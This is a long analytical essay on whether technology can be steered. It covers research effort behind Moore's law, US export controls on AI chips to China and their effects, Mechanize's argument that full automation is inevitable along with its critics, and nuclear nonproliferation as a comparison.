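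The engineers who wrote the roadmaps set targets and dates without knowing how anyone would overcome the technical barriers ahead, and left competing suppliers to find the methods. The Office of Scientific Research and Development had worked in a similar way with its contractors during the war. The argument against planning is correct that no head office could have designed these chips in advance, but an industry could still agree on when it wanted them and what they should do.

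It is hard to say how much the roadmaps contributed. Chips had improved at roughly Moore's pace for a quarter of a century before the first roadmap, so the roadmaps cannot have started the trend. In the second half of the 1990s companies began to introduce a new generation every two years instead of every three, partly because each tried to beat the published date. Fisher and Severini observed a similar race in AI, where companies push for rapid progress because they expect it. But setting a target was not enough to make a difficult technology arrive on time. The industry hoped that by the 2000s it could use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns with light of a very short wavelength, but companies first mass-produced chips with it in 2019.

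### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law looks like a technology advancing under its own power, but the effort behind it grew enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They measure the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. In their framework,

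growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

A quantity that doubles every two years grows at a constant rate. If each researcher contributes an eighteenth as much to that rate as before, the industry needs 18 times as many researchers to maintain it. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), citing an earlier version of the paper, puts the decline in productivity at about 6.8% a year, so the number of researchers needed doubles about every ten years.

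Without this extra effort, chip density would have grown far more slowly. If each doubling takes 15% more research than the one before, the research needed per doubling rises roughly 18-fold over 42 years and 21 doublings. With a constant number of researchers, the first doubling would still have taken two years, but after that each would have taken 15% longer than the one before. The industry would have managed only about ten doublings in 42 years, making chips about a thousand times denser instead of two million times.

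A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the paper's title. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling took it from 32 million to 64 million times its original level. According to the comment, it is unsurprising that this takes many more people than the first doubling did, and there is no reason to treat constant exponential growth as normal. The criticism is fair, but it strengthens the case against determinism, because if exponential growth is not the normal state of a technology, somebody has to pay to sustain it.

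Bloom and colleagues write that exponential growth results from large increases in research effort that offset falling productivity. People can fund, tax or withhold that effort. In the formula, permanently halving the number of researchers would double the time to the next doubling. One country could not easily impose such a cut on a worldwide industry, because companies would move their research elsewhere. It would have much more power if it controlled something other countries could not do without.

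### Few suppliers

AI chips come close to meeting that condition. WireScreen (2026), a supply-chain data company, estimates that the American company Nvidia accounts for about 85% of the AI chips in data centres. Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, for Nvidia and most of its rivals. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly and comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines.

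American law applies to the foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. If a factory abroad uses American technology, software or equipment to make certain products, it needs an American licence to sell them to restricted customers. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment. The United States applied the rule to chips for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to ship EUV machines to China.

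Sandberg found that restrictions can work under these conditions, when infrastructure is large, expensive and visible and there are few points of decision. The Quillette essay disagrees, on the grounds that AI chips "circulate far more freely" than nuclear materials and are far easier to distribute or conceal. This is true of a finished chip, which fits in a suitcase, but not of the factory that made it or an EUV machine, which is about the size of a bus and needs constant maintenance by its manufacturer. The ease of smuggling chips therefore does not show that a government cannot restrict the capacity to make them.

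### Four years of export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), a report from the think tank CSIS, called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The main changes since then have tightened the controls, loosened them and tightened them again.

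| Date | American measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia offers China the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia offers the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | China opens an antitrust investigation of Nvidia |
| January 2025 | Proposes worldwide licensing in three groups of countries | The next administration abandons it in May |
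| Spring 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | The government approves sales in August for 15% of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case approval of the more powerful H200 | China holds up many of the imports |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting AI chips abroad to Chinese companies | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China |

The first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia responded by reducing the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Slower connections matter because developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. But each chip could still calculate as fast as before. The 2023 rule closed this gap by applying limits to a chip's total performance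 and its performance relative to its size.

American officials took a year to restrict the H800 chip and about a year and a half to restrict the H20. They took even longer to restrict chip rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. An October 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" based in China, without specifying whether this covered renting. The Commerce Department now maintains that it always did, but published explicit controls only in November 2026, three years after the rule. This is strong evidence for the modest form of the pace argument, that rules lag behind the companies they govern.

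No technical development forced the United States to reverse its policy and allow sales of the H20 or the H200 to China. In August 2025 it approved H20 sales in return for a share of the proceeds, and former officials objected that it was trading national security decisions for money. JD Supra (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China for a 25% fee. The H200 has more than three times the processing performance of the A100, which the United States had considered too powerful for China in 2022. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible, defended the change in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

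The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps the number of any given chip, such as the H200, shipped to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and buyers must screen their own customers.

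China, which wants its technology companies to use Chinese chips, then restricted the imports itself. Forkast (2026) reports that the United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies in May 2026, but that the deals stalled awaiting Chinese approval. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

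The American rule on renting computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips. Exporters now also need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so nobody can yet measure the rule's effect.

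Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its licensed older chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these sales, but did not explain why. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of sales to China, had lost his post in a scandal that also raised questions about chip smuggling, though he soon returned.

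Congress may make the controls harder to reverse. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the leaders of both chambers had agreed by early December to attach three bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would further restrict chipmaking equipment, including from allied countries. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported AI chips. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one when Eastland wrote.

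### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's computing power, or compute, differ mainly in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, a share that had fallen over time. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in compute equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world total, so smuggling probably adds more than half to what Chinese companies own legally.

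Chinese companies also rent computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and rented capacity together equal 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This is about an eighth of the world's compute. Most of it comes from Chinese chips and renting, which suggests that the November 2026 rule could matter more than tighter controls on direct sales. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

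Smuggling is hard to measure, but customs records contain traces of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps are a common sign of smuggling, though they can also arise because customs offices classify the same goods differently.

The controls are only one cause of China's small share. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and other restricted countries had provided 20–25% of its data centre revenue, so a drop to 5%, or even to an eighth, is large. But American cloud companies have since increased their spending so much that China's share would probably have fallen anyway. Beijing's own restrictions reduced it further. An H200 can calculate about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong provide nearly as much compute as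 Epoch's median estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025.

### The lag of Chinese models

Despite this difference in compute, the best Chinese AI models are not far behind. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI and the British government's AI Security Institute have both estimated that these models trail the best American ones by several months. If time horizons double every four months, a six-month lag means the leading American models can do tasks almost three times as long.

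One reason for the short lag is efficiency. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took less than two months on 2,048 H800 chips, at a rental cost of about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments but is still remarkably low. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that chip scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations Chinese developers have published.

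More efficient methods do not remove an advantage in compute. American companies can use DeepSeek's published methods too, and a company with eight times as many chips as its rival keeps that ratio when both become more efficient. But greater efficiency lets a developer with few chips reach a particular level of ability sooner. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a developer with an eighth of its rival's compute could reproduce the rival's result about two years later without acquiring another chip.

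The lag seems to be shorter than that, probably because total compute is a poor guide to the compute used to train any one model. Companies use most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. A country with an eighth of the world's compute can put enough of it into one training run to stay close to the frontier, but has far less left to run the finished model for millions of users. Chinese developers can also train their models on answers from American models.

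The short lag also doesn't show that China can manage without American chips. WireScreen reports that only two of 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China. If this is right, the models are close to the frontier partly because the companies best placed to use American chips got access to them through smuggling and renting, despite the controls.

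### What the controls changed

Export controls did not stop the development of AI in China. They probably delayed it, but no one can say by how much, because China's lag of several months also reflects American companies' larger budgets and earlier start. The gap in chips is wider. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts Chinese data centre chips five to ten years behind those of Nvidia and AMD, though much of this gap existed before 2022. The controls have come closest to stopping the use of EUV machines in China, because Chinese chip makers cannot buy them from the only company that sells them.

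There is much stronger evidence that the controls imposed conditions. Nvidia redesigned its products three times for the Chinese market, and the licences for the H200 specified how many chips it could sell and who had to test them. Some conditions were easy to avoid. The Congressional Research Service describes how Huawei sold its Honor phone business in 2020 to a consortium linked to the Chinese government. The United States did not restrict Honor after the sale, so it could again license technology from American firms.

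The most disputed effect is redirection. Huang has long argued that shutting American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors, and Chinese production has grown. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. In 2025 Chinese companies together delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%. Forkast now puts that share at 8%.

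There is good reason to expect restrictions on Nvidia to help Huawei improve its chips, much as feed-in tariffs helped the makers of early solar panels. Chinese companies that would have preferred American chips have to buy Huawei's, and their purchases pay for the production that may eventually make those chips good.

But market shares exaggerate the effect. Suppose China buys a million foreign chips and 500,000 domestic ones, so that domestic makers have a third of the market. If the United States blocks three-quarters of the foreign chips, the domestic share rises to two-thirds without any extra production. Chip counts also don't reflect how powerful each chip is. Huawei's output overstated what Chinese factories could do, because TSMC made some of its Ascend chips, which Huawei ordered through other design companies. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2014, eight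 years before the October 2022 controls, so some of the growth would have happened without them.

Export controls on chips give Huawei more customers, but controls on chipmaking equipment limit how much it can produce for them. So far the limits on production seem to matter more. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's output could still grow even as that percentage falls, because Nvidia's is growing so fast.

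China has also used its own suppliers as leverage. It processes most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and magnets. In July 2025 the United States lifted its restrictions on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that in November 2026 China threatened countermeasures against the latest controls. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium and two other minerals to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire soon after. A government that depends on its rival for something important may be unable to maintain even a well-designed restriction.

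Whether a rival supply chain emerges may now depend largely on memory. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. But in September 2025 the Congressional Research Service noted that ChangXin Memory Technologies, the company leading China's effort to make such memory, was still not on the main American list of restricted companies and could buy American equipment. If ChangXin succeeds, Epoch's forecast for Huawei will prove too low, partly because American policy allowed those purchases.

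## Mechanize's essay on the inevitability of automation

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that a government can only postpone a technology its rivals badly want. The three founded Mechanize, a San Francisco company that aims to automate all human work. Their essay is perhaps the strongest recent version of the claim that nobody can control what technology emerges. It contradicts the American officials who imposed the chip controls in the belief that a government can hold such a technology back.

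### From the telephone to the cleaning robot

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They think physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the future, so people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they decide.

Their first evidence is inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876 the lawyers of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones, so it seems people would have had telephones even without Bell. A more recent example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that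 enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020.

Separated societies also arrived at similar tools. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' ancestors had lived apart from Europeans for more than 10,000 years, yet the Aztecs had irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to how vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, separately evolved eyes that work like cameras.

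Barnett and colleagues argue that people have been able to refuse a technology when it had a substitute. Countries could restrain nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so several countries built them and kept them despite efforts to limit their spread. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like an exception, but argue that it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

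Mechanize concludes that people will develop any technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and thinks full automation does. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a company can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. The same reasoning applies to nearly every job, and a country that refuses to automate will fall far behind the others. Mechanize writes that "delaying or regulating" the use of such a technology "may be possible", but that forgoing it entirely is not.

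### Who gains from the belief

The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes Besiroglu telling an audience, "Our goal is to fully automate work". Zvi's *You Better Mechanize* quotes the company's launch announcement, in which the founders say they will develop virtual work environments. The founders came from Epoch AI, and Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu "a traitor" for leaving to start the company.

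An engineer who believes that full automation will happen anyway has less reason to turn down a job at Mechanize. Drago calls this belief "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved, because the belief frees people from blame for what they build.

The founders' interest is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it does not refute their argument. They may also have believed it before they started the company, since one participant in an online discussion of the essay recalled that the three had similar views well before then. Drago has an interest too, because his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI models that work on behalf of individual people, and he gains if engineers and investors think there is an alternative to full automation.

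### Earlier forms of determinism

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that the search for the most efficient method in every field had become a force that people served rather than directed. The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and put much of the blame on people who let technology drift without asking what it would do to them. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* similarly warns that people who herald a future driven by technology are in effect advising citizens to give up their part in choosing it.

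In *Convergence*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) came closer to Mechanize's argument. He drew on the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who in 1922 listed nearly 150 simultaneous discoveries and asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once people had railways and electric motors. Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is more modest, since it does not specify the order or date of inventions.

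In a 2015 typology of technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that its supporters and critics can both be right at different scales, which helps to explain why they often talk past each other. A historian who studies one workshop for ten years will see people making choices, while someone who compares whole societies over centuries will see them adopt much the same tools. Dafoe proposed that competition causes this similarity, because societies that adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger tend to conquer, outgrow or be copied by the others. Barnett and colleagues rely on the same mechanism when they predict that countries without full automation will fall behind.

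### How often two people invent the same thing

A list of simultaneous inventions shows that they happen, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers several attempts to measure the rate. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, then did his own count for major inventions.

| Discoveries examined | Share that more than one person or team made |
|---|---|
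| Research projects of academics surveyed in 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patents applied for in 1996–2012 | about 0.02% |
| About 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% |

The patent figure is low partly because inventors do not apply when they find that someone else already holds a patent. Potter's figure includes near-successes. Adding serious attempts that failed and earlier descriptions that could plausibly have worked raises it to 55%.

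The rate is much higher for major inventions, probably because important problems attract more people. Clancy reports that the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. He also uses the rates to estimate how likely a discovery is to remain unmade if its author abandons it. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of making it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will within 20 years. For an important discovery, he supposes a 10% chance each year, which lowers that probability to 12%.

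Rivals usually stop work once someone has succeeded, so Potter's count misses people who would have succeeded a little later. How long the world would have waited for a replacement depends on how close together the successes were. If other inventors would succeed at a constant random rate, and 38% of inventions had a second inventor within two years, the average wait would have been about four years. If the 38% covers ten years instead, the average wait would have been about 21 years. Potter set no fixed period, so his count is consistent with either figure.

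The GPT-4 example is also weak evidence about dates. It suggests that a company will train a model soon after it can afford the computing power, but not that the computing power had to be affordable by 2020. That depended on chip companies, which had kept Moore's law going only by employing ever more researchers. Drago adds that Google chose to publish the research behind today's language models, even though that was not the most profitable choice, and that wealthy donors who expected no return backed OpenAI as a nonprofit. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. His evidence is that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020, but this doesn't show when it would have arrived if Google had kept its research secret.

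### Toy wheels and Soviet mathematics

Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than 60 miles long. A review of Kelly's book in American Scientist raised a similar question. The usual explanation is that Mesoamericans had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas. The llamas are weak support for his case, since they lived in the Andes, thousands of miles from the Maya roads. If carts were worth less in Mexico than in Spain, as a determinist can reasonably say, then local conditions decide whether people use an invention they already know about, and the sequence is less fixed than the stream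 comparison suggests.

The list of similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish also leaves out how far behind the Aztecs were in some technologies. In 1519 the Spanish had iron, gunpowder and ships that could cross an ocean, and the Aztecs had none of these. By then, people in the Near East had been smelting iron for more than 2,500 years. Perhaps the Aztecs would eventually have done so too, but the delay helped to decide which society conquered the other.

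Even the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses differ in design. In vertebrates the nerve fibres cross the front of the retina and leave through a blind spot, while in octopuses they run behind the retina, so an octopus has no blind spot.

Modern science offers a better test than the Aztecs, because war has divided scientists who started with the same knowledge. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which largely cut scientists off from the other side's journals and conferences. The share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%, and the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. After the Soviet Union opened up, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

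Still, American mathematics did not change dramatically when the Soviet results arrived. The most important ideas may have crossed the border earlier, or Americans may have found them independently. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but the branches and twigs are not. In a longer essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, he argues that policy can probably greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to turn up eventually in some form. One of his reasons is that a few designs get an early lead, often by accident, and then attract most of the later work, as the leading version of a technology does in Gans's model.

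### Bans on things that people can copy

The argument about substitutes explains why some restraints have lasted and others have not, which a simple belief in inevitability cannot do. However, the three examples of failed bans involve books, machine designs and software, which are all easy to copy, and Sandberg found that bans on such things tend to fail.

The essay also treats control as all or nothing in its examples. Protestantism never took hold in Spain or Italy, partly because of censorship. Barnett and colleagues do not estimate how long Britain's export ban delayed industry elsewhere, though delay is the effect one would expect from it.

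Governments have occasionally kept even an easily copied technology to themselves for a long time. A participant in the online discussion mentioned above gives the example of silk. From about 100 BCE until sometime between 200 and 600 CE, China kept the method of making it from spreading westward, apparently by threatening to execute anyone who revealed it, although foreigners had strong reasons to want it. The participant grants that such secrets were far easier to keep then than now.

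Barnett and colleagues could answer that silk was a luxury and gave nobody an overwhelming advantage. They could say something similar about any technology that people have managed to restrain, which is Drago's main objection. He says the thesis cannot be falsified, because its defenders judge whether a technology was decisive by whether people developed it. The claim also narrows over the essay, from nearly all technologies and the order in which they appear to only those with quick and overwhelming advantages.

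The narrower claim could be tested if someone rated the advantages of many technologies before knowing which ones governments would manage to restrain, and set a date by which the others should exist. Barnett and colleagues do neither, so they can say that full automation is merely late if people still have jobs in 2100. Their chosen examples therefore support the claim less than they seem to, though the claim could still be true.

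Solar subsidies are evidence against the broader claim but not the narrower one, because they were not an attempt to stop a technology with an overwhelming advantage.

### Whether rivals can agree

The cleaning robot example shows that a company can expand faster with robots than with human cleaners, but not that the robots will cost less. Full automation will outcompete human work only if the machines can do the whole job well enough at a lower price. Barnett and colleagues expect this in the long run but don't predict when, and they agree that for now AI will mostly assist workers.

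Drago thinks AI that assists people could stay competitive for much longer. He wants companies to build powerful tools for narrow fields and AI models that individuals control, and he expects such products to improve quickly because they will have many customers. But a few large companies can buy more than millions of individuals can, and their purchases would move full automation further along its own learning curve. Drago concedes he cannot guarantee success. If rivals compete without limits and machines become better and cheaper than people, the argument for eventual full automation is hard to resist.

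The dispute is then about whether rivals can limit their competition. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, says the essay has a major hole because it ignores how humanity's ability to act together could change. He thinks a civilisation able to act intentionally could choose which technologies to develop. Another participant in the discussion replied that developing this ability might take 100 to 500 years, whereas AI will transform society in 10 to 50.

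That reply is convincing if limiting AI requires humanity to act as a single decision-maker. But a limit might require much less. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could enforce an agreement. However, the United States relaxed its own chip controls within three years. Rivals could therefore reach an agreement, but it would be easy to undo.

Some societies have opted out of new technology. One participant in the same discussion mentions Japan, which largely closed itself to foreigners in the 17th century and did without many European inventions for over 200 years. This ended when American warships arrived in 1853, much as Dafoe's account of competition would predict. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, mentions the Amish, who still refuse much modern technology, but notes that in feudal times stronger neighbours would have conquered a less efficient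 society.

Keller calls himself a technodeterminist and thinks that how people produce things largely shapes their society, but he rejects Mechanize's conclusion. He points out that plenty of water is not at the bottom of the ocean, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. He also compares how British colonies became independent. He argues that Britain was going to lose them all eventually, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who knew in 1940 that the empire would end could not have predicted from that alone how many Indians would survive its end.

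### What will exist, when, in what form and who will own it

The evidence supports a modest form of inevitability. When many people can see that an invention would be valuable, and science allows it, someone will probably make it eventually. Even this does not fully cover automation, because lists of simultaneous inventions include only successes, so they cannot show how often people pursue a valuable technology without getting it. For example, researchers have worked on nuclear fusion power stations since the 1950s, and nobody yet sells electricity from one.

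The evidence for a fixed date is much weaker. In The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, Kelly recalls seeing a working picture phone at the New York World's Fair in 1964, when everyone expected to have one soon, but it was 45 years before he was using one in ordinary life. The people who thought the technology inevitable were right, but a company that had relied on their timetable would have gone bankrupt. The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile* quotes a similar prediction from 2012, that half of American colleges would disappear within 50 years and that "nothing can stop it". Whether those colleges disappear will depend partly on public funding and the law.

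Form and ownership depend even more on people's decisions. The telephone is one of the best examples of an invention that was bound to happen, but who owned it depended on patent law. Western Union, the country's main telegraph company, held the rights to Gray's version and fought Bell's company in court until 1879, when the dispute ended in Bell's favour. Under different rules, Western Union might have controlled the telephone as well.

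Who owns the machines would matter far more if they did all the work. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett expects people to live on dividends, welfare payments, donations and a few jobs in which customers prefer a human. Most of those sources of income depend on tax and property laws. Legislatures can write these laws before full automation, and the essay's argument about efficiency does not determine their content.

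Even people who accept that a technology is coming can therefore affect what it does by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom gave the name "differential technological development" to the strategy of speeding up protective or safer technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose a dangerous tool will take 10 years to develop and the defence against it will take 12. If extra money makes work on the defence a quarter faster, it will be ready in 9.6 years, about five months before the tool instead of two years after it. The money would prevent two years of exposure even though both technologies were inevitable.

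Drago argues that defenders' software can in principle be built before attackers', since "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." In practice the two are hard to separate, because funding a program that finds security flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Building defences first also requires somebody to recognise the danger early, when forecasts are least reliable. The strategy fails if the defence takes much longer than expected, which is one reason for a government to combine it with measures that delay the dangerous technology.

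Barnett and colleagues partly concede that the date of automation can change, since they ask engineers to help bring it about sooner. They oppose delay because it would postpone medical cures that could extend billions of lives. Keller also worries about the people who would die waiting for useful technology, such as self-driving cars, but answers that a faster transition leaves society less time to prepare and increases every risk that comes with it. Both sides argue about the harms of an earlier or later date, so both assume that people can influence it.

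## Nuclear weapons and edited human embryos

Barnett and colleagues expect people to refuse a technology only when it offers no quick and overwhelming advantage. If they are right, nuclear weapons should have spread to most of the countries able to build them, because nothing else gives an army so much power. By the same reasoning, countries should find it easy to refrain from editing the genes of human embryos, because the first edited children would need about 20 years to grow up and a rival country could safely wait to see the results.

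### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that, unless his efforts succeeded, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (HistoryCentral, *Press Conference March 21, 1963*). His forecast is close to exponential growth, doubling every five or six years. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel probably had untested weapons. The number of nuclear states reached nine in 2006, when North Korea carried out its first test, and has not grown since. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

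The difference between the forecast and the outcome does not measure what treaties achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger. He had also been wrong before. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes him in a 1960 election debate predicting that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. Only five had nuclear weapons by then, and the main treaty against their spread came four years later.

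The word "capacity" may explain much of the earlier forecast's error. Many rich countries could have built a bomb, but not all of their governments wanted one. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), cited estimates that 40 countries or more knew how to make nuclear weapons. If those estimates were right, fewer than a quarter of the countries that could have nuclear weapons actually have them.

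### Inspectors, suppliers and allies

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear states under the treaty. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets IAEA inspectors check its civilian nuclear industry. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear states promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

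Inspections work because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. To get that much, a country must process at least three and a half tonnes of natural uranium, and in practice about six, because enrichment plants leave some of the uranium-235 behind. Inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. A bomb can also use plutonium, but making it requires a reactor and a plant to extract it from used fuel.

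This system can miss what a country does not declare. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, but each country decides whether to accept it.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. Supporters of the treaty also argue that inspections let governments see what their neighbours are doing, which makes cheating riskier and gives governments less reason to build a bomb out of fear.

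In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main nuclear suppliers formed a group to agree on what they would export and under what conditions. Knowledge was much harder to contain than uranium, and Pakistan still obtained enrichment technology because the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands and bought parts from European companies. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

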